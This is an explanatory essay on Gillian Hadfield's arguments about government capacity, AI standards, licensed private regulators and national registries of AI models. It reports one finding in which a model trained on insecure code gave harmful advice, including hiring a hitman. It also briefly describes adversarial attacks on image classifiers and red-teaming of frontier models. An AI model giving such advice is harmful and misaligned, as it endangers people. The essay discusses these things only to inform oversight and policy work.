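# Gillian Hadfield on government capacity and the pace of AI regulation

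## Why Hadfield thinks governments cannot keep up with AI

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist at Johns Hopkins University, studies how societies make rules and how they could make better ones for AI. In the 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, Hadfield argued that legal systems were struggling to keep up with a fast-moving global economy, and suggested that private companies could compete to supply regulation under government supervision. Two years later, Hadfield and Jack Clark applied the idea to AI. Hadfield was then at the University of Toronto and affiliated with OpenAI, while Clark worked at OpenAI and is now at Anthropic, so both have had ties to the companies their argument is about.

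Clark and Hadfield (2020) first made this argument in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a preprint that dates from December 2019. Hadfield and Clark (2023) rewrote it in *Regulatory Markets* a few months after the release of ChatGPT, and Hadfield and Clark (2026) published its present form under the same title in the law journal *Jurimetrics*. All three papers begin by explaining why governments cannot keep up with AI and end by proposing licensed private regulators, but a reader can accept the explanation without accepting the proposal.

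### A mismatch of tools

Hadfield starts with the lag between the speed of technological change and the speed of lawmaking, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. A company can release a model as soon as it is ready, while a legislature has to draft, negotiate and vote on a law, and an agency then has to write the detailed rules. The paper's own publication history shows how quickly AI develops, since OpenAI had released GPT-2 a few months before the preprint and had reached GPT-5 by the time the journal article came out.

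Public bodies are also short of money and engineers. Clark and Hadfield note that in 2017 the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development. They call such data coarse, and because the comparison covers research in general, it doesn't show how much money a regulator would need. They add that most people who design regulation trained in the humanities and social sciences. They saw the result in the US Congressional hearings on Cambridge Analytica, where legislators showed how little they understood about the harvesting of millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns.

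Their most telling example is the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people demand the removal of obsolete search results but leaves the search engines to judge the demands. By 2016 Google estimated that its internal panels were evaluating close to 600 claims a day. A private company was doing the work of a court because, in Clark and Hadfield's view, governments had neither the funds nor the technical staff to do it.

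A legislature that knows little about AI tends to learn about it from the companies it means to regulate. According to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, company-sponsored briefings fill this gap in the US Congress, and many of the people who understand AI well already work for the companies with the most at stake.

Hadfield and Clark think the difficulty of regulating AI goes beyond the familiar problems of speed and resources. They write of a "fundamental mismatch" between the tools of government and the solutions that AI needs. Governments regulate through the text of statutes, regulations and court judgments. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules that turn inputs into decisions, and a regulator can ask the programmer to take reasonable care. In machine learning, the programmer writes a learning procedure, which produces the rules from data.

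Some models are easy to understand. Suppose a bank uses a simple linear regression to predict loan repayment from a customer's age, gender and credit score. The finished model consists of four numbers, three coefficients and a constant, so anyone can see what it will do and correct it. A large language model has billions or even trillions of such numbers. Its makers want it to find patterns that humans miss, which makes its answers hard to check, and its users apply it in settings that its makers never tested. Drug regulators can draw on centuries of method and statistics, and car regulators on long experience of accidents. Hadfield and Clark argue that most of the equivalent methods for AI do not exist yet, so even a parliament that could pass a law overnight would not know what to put in it.

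They illustrate this with Canada's safety rules for toys. A doll or plush toy fails if its outer fabric, held at an angle of 45 degrees, ignites within one second of contact with a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. Manufacturers and inspectors both know exactly what to test. A law that requires an AI system to be "fair" gives them nothing to measure. Statisticians have proposed many measures of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all.

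Suppose, for example, that two groups each have 100 loan applicants, and that 60 in the first group and 40 in the second would repay. A lender with perfect foresight would approve exactly those people, so the approval rates would differ. If the law demands equal rates, say 50 and 50, the lender has to turn away ten people in the first group who would repay and lend to ten in the second who will default. Either outcome could be called "fair", so the word alone doesn't settle which one the law requires.

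Hadfield and Clark use the term "technical deficit" for the lack of technical detail in law about how AI systems must perform. They find that the terms "explainable" and "robust" lack this detail as much as "fair" does.

### Why standards do not fill the gap

Governments know that the detail is missing, and almost all have looked to standard-setting organizations to supply it. These are private bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE, that write technical standards for industry. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law. The United States and the United Kingdom have encouraged companies to follow standards without requiring it. Hadfield and Clark call the expectation that these bodies will supply the missing detail a "false hope".

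They do not object to private standards as such. Makers of aircraft software in the United States can show that they meet federal safety rules by following DO-178C, a detailed standard from a private association. In 1836 the Franklin Institute, also private, drew up safety standards for steam boilers, which kept exploding on riverboats. Everyone agreed that boilers should not explode, so the matter did not need a vote.

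ISO/IEC 42001, the ISO standard that contains requirements for AI systems, has too little of this kind in it. A business has to adopt an AI policy, choose objectives such as fairness and explainability, assess the system's impact on them, employ competent staff and keep logs. Because the business sets its own objectives, it could comply in full while deciding alone what fairness means and how much unfairness to tolerate. The AI Act is likewise mostly management-based regulation, which requires firms to assess their own risks and plan how to manage them, and the standards bodies have responded with procedures for managing risk.

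ISO's 2021 technical report on bias, ISO/IEC TR 24027, is more specific, but Hadfield and Clark object to it too. The report covers sources of bias (in human thinking, data and engineering decisions), statistical metrics for detecting it and methods for treating it. They argue that engineers are the wrong people to decide what counts as discrimination. Elsewhere in the economy, that decision belongs to judges, juries and specialised regulators, who use legal ideas such as disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral hurts one group more than another, and who ultimately answer to the public. A committee that picks a metric takes part of that decision from them. Leaving value choices about AI to private bodies that do not answer to the public creates what Hadfield and Clark call the democratic deficit.

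Hadfield and Clark also worry about how the committees work. Most members work for the companies that will adopt the standards, and ISO sells the results. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for the fourteen AI standards that existed in the summer of 2022, and the licence forbade them to share the copies. In March 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have free access to standards that EU law relies on. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman pressed the European Commission for more openness about how the AI standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Hadfield and Clark would welcome openness but do not think it would solve the problem, because a committee of engineers would still have no mandate to choose between competing values.

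The two complaints leave a standards body few options, because vague standards don't help and precise standards on contested questions exceed its role. Hadfield and Clark separate contested questions from technical ones by asking whether people agree on the goal. This test is harder to apply than the boiler example suggests, because people who all want boilers not to explode may still disagree about how much to pay for thicker iron.

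### How the claim changed

Hadfield's claim about government has changed over time. In the 2019 version, Clark and Hadfield stressed that public regulation runs on a time scale "much slower than AI progress" and that governments have "limited public funds". *A new model for regulating AI*, published in the Canadian lawyers' magazine National Magazine, summarized their argument as one about "cash-strapped governments" facing a technology that moves too fast. The early complaint about standards bodies was also partly about innovation. These bodies work by committee, vote and consensus, and a standard may stagnate once it becomes dominant.

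By April 2023, Hadfield and Clark put governments' lack of technical knowledge first. They wrote in their abstract that legislatures and regulators "lack the specialized technical knowledge" to turn public demands into legal requirements. In the 2026 abstract they wrote, more mildly, that legislatures and regulators "face significant challenges" in rapidly translating legal requirements into technical ones. They also revised a sentence in the body of the paper so that it faults regulators' approaches rather than the regulators themselves. The 2023 wording was that government regulators knew that they "lack the technical capacity" to make more precise policy choices, which became in 2026 that governments are aware of the "technical deficit of existing approaches".

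Between the two versions, it became harder to defend a flat statement that governments lack the knowledge, which may help explain the change. In October 2023 a US executive order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop benchmarks for evaluating AI, and a month later the United Kingdom set up an AI Safety Institute to run evaluations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but his administration's later AI Action Plan again gave the agency a role in setting standards.

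The newer claim also describes a problem that is harder to solve by hiring. Hadfield and Clark argue that even if the state could recruit top engineers, those engineers would lack the incentives and support to invent regulatory technology, meaning tools, including AI, that monitor, test or constrain what regulated firms and their systems do. "This is just not what the public sector is good at," they write. For the view that governments are not built to take the necessary risks, they cite only Hadfield's own 2017 book, which is thin support for a premise so important to their argument.

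### Europe and China

The EU's experience supports much of Hadfield's diagnosis. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU enacted it in 2024. ChatGPT appeared in between, and lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for high-risk systems. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with updates to October 2026. In mid-2026, partly because the standards were missing, the EU amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The last of the rules will take effect more than seven years after the proposal.

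As of October 2026 one harmonised standard was ready. It is EN 18286, which covers AI providers' quality management systems, as the Spanish engineers' site Ingenieros.es reported in *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). The first standard therefore deals with company procedures, which was Hadfield and Clark's complaint about ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which does not carry the same presumption of compliance.

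This is better evidence for the technical deficit than for the slowness of government. Lawmakers took about three years to finish the whole Act, while the private standards bodies have had longer than that and have finished one document. Anyone who wants to hand regulation to private organizations therefore has to explain why theirs would be faster. Clark and Hadfield's early remark about committees and consensus is the beginning of an answer.

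Europe also supplies a counterexample. The Digital Services Act makes large platforms disclose more about how their recommendation algorithms work and offer users an alternative. The Digital Markets Act forbids the biggest platforms from ranking their own products above those of competitors. In both cases, elected lawmakers set substantive limits on algorithmic systems in ordinary legal text. "They take a stand," Hadfield and Clark wrote approvingly in 2023. The mismatch seems to be worse when a law has to specify how well a system must perform than when it can simply forbid a business practice.

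China fits Hadfield's argument less well because it has set numerical requirements. Its rules for generative AI took effect in August 2023, and by 2024 a committee of the state's standardization administration had turned them into tests. According to Hadfield and Clark, a developer needs a library of at least 10,000 keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 questions for checking the model's output. It also needs two sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse to answer and one that it should not refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first set and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a developer cannot pass with a model that refuses everything.

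This is the chatbot equivalent of the toy test, and the Chinese government had it within about a year. Hadfield and Clark attribute the speed partly to China's political system, in which the law gives the ruling party a presence inside private companies and the state can intervene directly in what they build. They also note that nobody knows how the tests affect the models' quality or cost. A fixed bank of questions can show whether a model refuses those questions and others like them, but it is much less informative about a general system used by millions of people, which was the original difficulty. Still, the Chinese tests count against the strong form of the claim that governments cannot keep up with AI. A state can write measurable requirements for AI quickly if it has decided what it wants, though democracies are slow to decide.

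### The case for building capacity

Others accept much of this description of government but draw the opposite conclusion. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) borrow the idea of "technical debt" from programmers, who use the term for hasty shortcuts that make later work on their code harder. They argue that regulatory debt builds up when a government stretches old laws to cover new technologies instead of passing suitable ones. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. This fits poorly with the view that government is slow, since the executive branch moved fast, but it did so using a law meant for other purposes. The legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman consider this way of governing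 less transparent, less accountable and less stable than ordinary regulation.

Ramzanali and Lenhart want Congress to create a new expert agency with powers over safety testing, transparency, competition and data protection. They doubt that private oversight can substitute for it. Their example is FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. FINRA enforces laws that Congress passed, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises and approves its work. They argue that FINRA would not function without nearly a century of securities law.

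Moran (2026) notes in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* that Congress had an in-house technology think tank until 1995, when it lost it under Newt Gingrich, and argues that Congress should rebuild it. If Moran is right, the ignorance on display at the Cambridge Analytica hearings resulted from a decision that Congress can reverse.

Hadfield and Clark agree that governments need more experts of their own, and say that even supervising private regulators would require them. A well-staffed agency and a private regulator would both still have to work out what "fair" or "robust" means for a particular system and how to measure it. Hadfield and Clark disagree with the agency's advocates about who will invent these methods. They expect companies competing for the work to do it first, because a market can draw investors and engineers to the problem in a way that a public budget cannot.

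## The 2019 proposal for licensed private regulators

In December 2019, Clark and Hadfield proposed a market in which independent companies or nonprofits, called private regulators, would sell regulation as a service to the firms the government wants to regulate. The government would decide what results it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that can show that their methods achieve those results. Every firm in the industry would have to buy from a licensed regulator, but it could choose which one and switch later.

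A private regulator can do much of what a public agency does, including writing rules, inspecting its clients and, if the government authorizes it, fining them. It can also use technical tools. For example, Clark and Hadfield suggest that a regulator of self-driving cars might collect data from its clients' vehicles and use machine learning to detect behaviour that makes accidents more likely.

The regulators compete on cost and efficiency. They are not meant to compete on how well they meet the public goal, because a regulator that misses it should not have a licence. Suppose two regulators both keep their clients' cars under the accident limit. One has engineers review every software update, which takes a month, and the other has built an automatic test that takes a day. Car makers will prefer the faster regulator, and its rival will have to improve or lose business.

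The government audits the results. In banking, for example, it could check random samples of transactions from each regulator's clients for money laundering. If one regulator's clients do badly, the government can attach conditions to that regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it.

The proposal differs from self-regulation, in which an industry sets its own goals and checks its own work. Clark and Hadfield want the government to set the goals and independent companies to do the checking, and no firm could opt out. Their proposal is closer to outcome-based regulation, in which government sets the required results and leaves the method open. Hadfield prefers this to detailed rules, since a government that cannot write technical requirements for AI may still be able to say what it wants AI to achieve. Ordinary outcome-based regulation leaves each firm to find its own method, but in a regulatory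 market the private regulator finds it and can spread the cost of the research over many clients.

Hadfield and Clark hope to solve both the technical deficit and the democratic deficit by having experts choose the methods and elected governments set the goals. However, they allow the goals to be principles as well as numbers, and one of their examples, "maintaining public confidence in road safety", would be about as hard for a regulator to measure as "fair".

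### Why a market would pay for regulatory technology

Hadfield wants a market mainly because it could draw engineers and investment away from the companies that build AI. Clark and Hadfield imagine OpenAI's safety and policy team leaving to become a startup, which would prove to governments that its tools work and then sell them to AI companies. In *An AI regulation strategy that could really work*, Hadfield hoped to attract "some of the venture capital and smart engineers" then working on AI itself. Clark and Hadfield add that investors could back several approaches at once and accept that some would fail. Companies might also share more data under contract with a private regulator than with a government they fear could misuse it.

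The best evidence for this comes from finance. After the 2008 crisis, governments required banks to report much more, and private vendors responded with software for stress tests, risk assessments and reports on derivatives trades. So a legal duty can create a market for compliance tools. But as Hadfield and Clark acknowledge, these vendors mostly automated rules that governments had already written. A private regulator of AI would have to start from a broad goal and work out the technical requirements itself, which is much harder.

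A private regulator may earn nothing extra for making AI safer than the law requires, because its clients want the cheapest service that satisfies the law. Clark and Hadfield suggest some rewards, such as good publicity from the government's oversight reports or temporary exclusive access to part of the market. Without such rewards, the market would mostly produce cheaper ways to meet the existing standard, and safety would improve only if the government raised that standard.

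### From drones to frontier models

Clark and Hadfield used the example of commercial drones that rely on image recognition. An attacker can fool such a system with an "adversarial" input, one designed to cause an error. In a well-known demonstration, researchers added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the model classified it as a gibbon with near certainty. Attackers can also alter physical objects that a camera sees. Researchers have proposed many defences and others have broken them, so a law that prescribed one defence could soon be out of date.

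The government would instead set an outcome, such as a limit on how often attacks succeed against drones in use. A national agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, or a city could set the limit. A company that wanted to regulate drones would apply to that agency or city for a licence and show that its methods met the limit. The government could then require drone makers, software developers and delivery companies to hire a licensed regulator.

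The regulator might keep a secret collection of attack types and test each client's model against them before the drones fly. A developer who knew the attacks could train a model to resist only those. The regulator could also help with adversarial training, in which a developer trains the model on manipulated inputs to make it resist them. This is expensive and can make a drone worse at its ordinary work, so regulators would compete to find defences that cost less and harm performance less while still meeting the government's limit.

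Cities could recognize each other's licences. If Los Angeles licensed Regulator A and San Francisco licensed Regulator B, a delivery company could hire either regulator and fly in both cities. Countries could do the same, which would let governments with little expertise rely on the vetting done by richer ones. But Clark and Hadfield warn that if governments all rely on each other, they may spend too little on oversight overall.

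In the 2026 article, Hadfield and Clark replace the drones with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the private regulators with companies that do independent red-teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave. The goal is to stop people from using the models to make biological weapons. The government would announce when it expected to license red-teaming companies and set a date by which every frontier developer must have a paid contract with one. Since nobody yet knows how to express the goal as a number, a group of experts would assess applicants on whether their testing gave "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on a model could not make non-state groups better at producing certain toxins. The experts would decide what this general principle meant in practice, re-examine the licensed companies often at first, and add specific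 requirements as they learned. Hadfield and Clark expect that existing research groups, such as the nonprofit evaluator METR, would either raise more philanthropic money or become startups to compete for the work.

### Four precedents

Clark and Hadfield compared their proposal with four existing schemes in which private bodies do regulatory work. They regarded two as failures and two as more promising.

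The first failure is that of the credit rating agencies, such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's, which grade bonds by the risk that the borrower will not repay. From the 1930s, American regulators built these grades into their own rules, for example by forbidding banks to buy low-rated bonds. In the 1970s the agencies began to charge bond issuers instead of investors. An issuer was now paying for a grade it needed to sell to banks and pension funds, and no public body checked whether the grades were right. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved certain agencies in 1973 without supervising them, and shielded them from lawsuits over bad ratings. Congress gave the SEC more power in 2006 but forbade it to regulate the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. In the 2008 crisis, whole classes of mortgage securities fell from the top grade to junk almost overnight.

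Clark and Hadfield conclude that private regulators need a public overseer that has a budget and can resist capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. They also want governments to protect competition, because as of 2019 two of the ten approved credit rating agencies dominated the market. The threat to revoke a licence must also be believable. It was hard to believe for the rating agencies because so many financial rules had come to depend on their ratings that the government could hardly do without them.

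The other failure involved the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after new software made the planes behave in ways that Boeing had documented poorly and pilots had not learned to handle. Under a program that the FAA created in 2005, approved manufacturers choose and manage the employees who certify aircraft on the agency's behalf. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 audit by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, *FAA Lacks an Effective Staffing Model and Risk-Based Oversight Process*. One FAA inspector, responsible for nearly 400 people doing such delegated work, had reviewed the work of only 9 in a year. The auditors' statistician thought that almost 60 would have been an appropriate sample.

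The auditors looked at six companies, including Boeing, and did not say which one this inspector oversaw, so the figure is evidence about the program and not specifically about Boeing. Their findings on Boeing were about staffing. The FAA had an office of about 40 people to oversee the company but had left that office out of its model for planning staff numbers, so it did not know whether 40 was enough.

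Clark and Hadfield think an independent regulator would have done better than Boeing's own employees. They imagine manufacturers spinning out a safety company, which the FAA would hold to a goal such as ensuring that typical pilots could learn to fly a new plane within a day. That company would have had a reason to test the software with pilots, and Boeing managers would not have been telling its staff to hurry. But the FAA would still have needed to be able to check the company's work, and the agency's difficulties continued after the crashes. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2024) again found weaknesses in the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production and made 16 recommendations. The FAA had carried out more than its minimum number of audits from 2021 to 2023, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024), but the inspector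 general doubted that these audits could confirm whether Boeing was following the rules.

The FAA could at least take back the work it had delegated. It stopped Boeing from issuing certificates for some new airplanes and had its own inspectors issue them instead. It let Boeing resume in July 2026, after months of review (FAA, 2026). A government without its own inspectors would have found it much harder to withdraw this power.

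The Medical Device Single Audit Program is one of the more hopeful precedents. A manufacturer hires one private auditor, and regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States can all use the report. These regulators jointly assess the auditors, partly by watching them at work. Clark and Hadfield thought joint assessment would also make capture less likely, since an auditor would have to win over several governments at once. They reported that participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018.

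The program has grown a good deal since. Ishibashi (2026), in *Using MDSAP in reliance*, a presentation from Japan's medical device regulator, counted 7,357 active facilities and 15 auditing organizations. Its early quarterly counts include 229 and 2,728 sites, so Clark and Hadfield's figures probably also refer to sites, not companies. Some of the growth is due to Canada. The program is compulsory only for manufacturers that want a Canadian licence, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP) Global QMS Progress* (2025), and Canada switched to it from its own older scheme in 2018 and 2019. This fits Clark and Hadfield's view that the government has to create the demand.

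The growth does not show that medical devices have become safer. In a 2024 survey in Japan that Ishibashi reports, 85 percent of respondents said the program had let them reduce on-site audits and 67.5 percent saw a cost benefit, which suggests a lighter burden on companies. The program also gives auditors little room to innovate, because they all work from the same public manual, which follows an ISO standard for quality management. Clark and Hadfield admit that its requirements may be "highly prescriptive". Governments have also kept their own inspectors. South Korea accepts the program's reports in place of an on-site inspection, but still sends inspectors if a report contains one grade 5 problem or two grade 4 problems, according to a Korean official at the same workshop.

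The last precedent, legal services in England and Wales, looks most like a regulatory market in its formal design. A 2007 Act set up the Legal Services Board, which approves and oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers. By 2019 there were nine such bodies. New kinds of legal business had won about a third of the market within three to six years, and they innovated more and had more satisfied customers. The regulators changed little, because hardly anyone could leave them. Most had grown out of the old professional bodies, and each regulated people with a particular title, such as solicitor or barrister, so a solicitor who wanted a different regulator would have needed a different qualification.

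Clark and Hadfield attribute this to poor design, since Parliament inherited its many regulators from the old professions and did not set out to make them compete. They think Parliament could have solved the switching problem fairly easily. They may be right, but then none of the four precedents shows regulators competing to invent better methods, which is the main purpose of the proposal.

### Whether a weak government could oversee the market

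A government that knows too little about AI to regulate the companies that build it may also know too little to regulate their private regulators. Under the proposal, it would still have to choose the outcomes, check whether each regulator achieved them, and revoke the licences of those that did not.

Clark and Hadfield reply that the government would have a smaller job, because it would oversee perhaps five or ten regulators instead of regulating, say, 1,000 AI companies. It could compare the information the regulators gave it, and each regulator would have a reason to report a competitor that was cheating.

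Licensing private regulators would still reduce the government's work, but by less than these numbers suggest, because the government can judge a regulator only by looking at its clients. Suppose ten regulators have 100 clients each. To estimate what share of each regulator's clients fall short, using the same standard as the FAA auditors' statistician (90 percent confidence, within 10 percentage points), the government would have to check about 41 clients of each regulator, or 410 companies in all. With five regulators of 200 clients each, the total would be about 255. That is much less work than checking all 1,000, but the government would still need people who could tell whether an AI system met the goal. Checking would be easier where the results show up in public statistics, as road accidents do.

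The numbers help much less with frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them. Clark and Hadfield acknowledge that two or three companies would be too few to support a competitive market of regulators. The results are also harder to observe. A government can count car accidents, but it cannot wait for a biological attack to find out whether a red-teaming company did its job. It would have to judge the company's tests directly, so its experts would need to understand AI model testing nearly as well as the company does. They would also have to decide what "high confidence" means, much as a standards committee has to decide what "fair" means.

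A stronger reply would be that judging a method is usually easier than inventing one. A government that could not have designed a good red-teaming test might still recognize one, especially if competing companies pointed out flaws in each other's tests. A small group of public experts could then achieve more than they could alone, though they would still need to be skilled.

Revoking a licence could be difficult even for a government with good experts. If five regulators shared an industry equally and one lost its licence, a fifth of the industry would need a new regulator at once. Clark and Hadfield would limit each regulator's market share and require regulators to hand over a client's test results when the client leaves. These measures would make a threat to revoke more believable, but easy switching also helps a company leave a regulator it finds too strict. This objection became more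 prominent once legislators took up the idea.

The market Hadfield proposes would still need the state. Jankovic (2020), in *What are regulatory markets?*, quotes Hadfield as calling for "hard government oversight" of it. In 2026 Hadfield and Clark were more explicit about what this oversight would require. Governments might need new agencies as well as more technical experts. Companies' fees to their regulators would cover part of the cost of regulation, but overseeing those regulators would still need "robust funding" from public budgets. Hadfield and Clark add that the model "cannot fix a lack of political will", and ask whether the United States would risk regulatory mistakes that could reduce its lead over China.

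## The 2023 proposal for a national registry of AI models

A regulatory market works only if the government can say what results it wants and check whether it is getting them. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a less demanding first step. Governments would keep a confidential register of the most powerful AI models, and using an unregistered one would be illegal. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Tim O'Reilly founded a technology publishing company.

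In *Building an Off Switch for AI* (2023), a talk to AI safety researchers, Hadfield recalled that the idea of a registry took shape about four days after she signed that spring's open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Governments could set up a registry straight away.

### What government could no longer see

Until ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, most AI systems did one job, such as telling malignant tumours from benign ones or predicting who would repay a loan. An identifiable business used each system, so a regulator worried about a lending algorithm knew which bank to ask. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, a PNAS article, Hadfield (2026) describes these systems as highly legible to the state. Legibility is James Scott's term for how far a state can see and identify what it governs. His examples include land maps and fixed surnames,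 which helped early states work out who owed them tax.

Hadfield argues that large language models are much less legible, partly because they have so many uses. In January 2024 a Canadian MP asked whether a law could define "high-impact" AI in a way that would last. Hadfield replied that lists of regulated uses would not be stable, because a system like GPT-4 would end up in "absolutely everything we're doing", according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #106 for Industry, Science and Technology*. The PNAS article compares such models to electricity, which governments regulate both directly and through the products that run on it.

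Nobody can yet explain why AI models behave as they do. When researchers trained a model on examples of insecure computer code, it also gave alarming advice on other subjects, such as suggesting that someone unhappy with their spouse hire a hitman.

Companies also build the most advanced models in secret. A regulator can buy a car and crash it, and patent law requires inventors to publish how their inventions work. But a frontier model costs tens of millions of dollars to train, too much for a university, and its maker keeps the methods as trade secrets. Outsiders can test whether a chatbot encourages self-harm by sending it questions, but they can't find out how often real users ask such things or be sure that the company hasn't changed the model since the test.

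This lack of information is a separate problem from slowness and lack of expertise. In April 2023 Hadfield and Clark stressed that legislatures and regulators had little technical knowledge. A government could partly fix that by hiring experts, but they would still know only what the companies chose to tell them. Hadfield points out that the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, disagree about the danger. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton believe that AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun finds the idea ridiculous. A government with no information of its own cannot easily judge who is right.

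### How the registry would work

Under the 2023 proposal, an American developer would have to register a model more powerful than GPT-4 with a secure government office, perhaps in the Commerce Department or the Department of Energy, before releasing it. The developer would disclose how much computing power and data it used for training, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, what tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. The model and the training data would stay with the developer. The developer would not have to meet any standard or pass any test, but it could face penalties for incomplete or false answers.

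Hadfield and colleagues set the threshold just above GPT-4, the most capable model at the time. Hadfield later explained that they meant it to mark the point at which government can no longer see what companies are building, not the point at which models become dangerous.

McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024), in *AI Model Registries*, a longer report that Hadfield co-wrote, worked out the details. In their example, a developer would have to register any model that meets at least one of these conditions:

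- It took at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) to train.
- Its training data contained at least 10¹⁴ tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
- It uses at least 10¹² parameters at a time when it runs.
- It took at least 10²³ operations to train, and it either learned mainly from data on a high-risk subject, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or has proved able to make such work easier.

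The lower limit for high-risk subjects would catch specialised models trained with a thousandth of the compute.

The proposal would also require businesses that buy access to an AI model to check that the model is registered. They could face a penalty if they didn't. Employers have a similar duty to check that new workers are allowed to work in the country, and banks have to check that a company opening an account is registered. The ban proposed in 2023 on using unregistered models covered individuals too, but in 2026 Hadfield wrote of penalties for commercial buyers. She calls this approach "distributed enforcement", because companies' own lawyers and compliance departments would do much of the checking. The requirement would also reach foreign developers who want customers in the country.

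Because customers would have to keep checking a model's registration, the government could use the registry as an off-switch. If one developer reported a dangerous capability that others had not tested for, the government could suspend registrations, and businesses would have to stop using the suspended models. Hadfield suggests that a customer's software might check a model's status every time it sends the model a request. In the 2023 talk, Hadfield added that the loss of customers would discourage investors, who put billions into frontier models because they expect to sell them.

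The switch would not delete a model, so a company that had downloaded an open one could keep running it on its own computers. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should cover such internal use. It might also be hard to suspend a model that hospitals and banks depended on, just as American regulators could hardly do without the credit rating agencies.

Hadfield hopes that the registry's staff would become the government's first real experts on frontier models, a "seed crystal" for any agency that later proved necessary. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run the registry themselves, with very little outsourcing, so the registry, unlike a regulatory market, would depend on public employees from the start. Collecting the disclosures would be fairly easy, but checking them would be harder, because a customer can confirm that a model is registered but not that its developer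 described it honestly. Developers also cannot disclose what they don't know, so a registry would do more to reduce secrecy than to address the lack of scientific understanding.

### Registering AI agents

In the PNAS article, Hadfield extended the idea to AI agents, which turn a general instruction into a plan and carry it out with tools such as email and websites. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has suggested testing whether an agent can turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. To pass, an agent might have to sign supply contracts, set prices and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might not know whom to sue.

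A corporation must register in the states where it does business and name someone to accept legal papers, so a creditor doesn't have to track down its shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar public record for AI agents. It could tie each agent to a person or business liable for what the agent does. Legislatures could instead make agents legal persons, able to own property and to sue and be sued. The agents would then need assets or insurance to pay claims. Hadfield thinks there is a "reasonable chance" that markets will need this if agents become as independent as their makers intend.

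Anyone dealing with an agent would have to check its registration, and the government could revoke the registration if the agent broke the law. The register of agents would have to be public because suppliers, customers and courts would need to consult it. The register of models could stay confidential because its purpose is to inform the government.

### Is a registry with an off-switch a licence?

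Others wanted to go further in 2023 and license AI developers, who would need permission before releasing a powerful model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND research organization, both supported licensing in testimony to the US Senate, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report on approval rules for frontier AI. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a version whose requirements included risk management and testing before release.

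Hadfield treated licensing developers as a possible later step. In an August 2023 interview, Rockefeller Foundation's *Gillian Hadfield on the Democratic Deficit in AI*, Hadfield called for national registries "at a minimum" and left licensing and testing to be discussed once they existed. *Submission to the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2023), Hadfield's brief to Canada's Parliament that November, called registration "a key step in developing a licensing regime", which policymakers might want in future. Asked at the December talk how the two differed, Hadfield said that developers on a registry only have to say who they are and what they have built, while a licence requires them to do things, such as run a particular test. As government added requirements, Hadfield said, "this evolves to a licensing regime."

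Several joint papers take a similar position. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wanted registration and reporting, but thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk AI and might be too burdensome for the models of the day. The paper's 24 authors, including Hadfield, did not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), including Hadfield, wrote in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that governments "must be prepared to license" the development of exceptionally capable future systems. That paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024.

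In October 2023, Hadfield signed a joint statement that went further. According to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories recommended mandatory registration for creating, selling or using models above a capability threshold. They also wanted developers of the most advanced models to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross certain "red lines", a requirement that would in effect make release subject to a licence.

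McKernon and colleagues recommended keeping licensing out of the registry because safety tests for AI were still immature. They define a licensing scheme as one that takes effect before a product reaches the market and allows its removal if it fails the requirements. Hadfield's registry would also take effect before release and let the government take a model off the market, so whether it counts as licensing by this definition depends on the grounds for removal.

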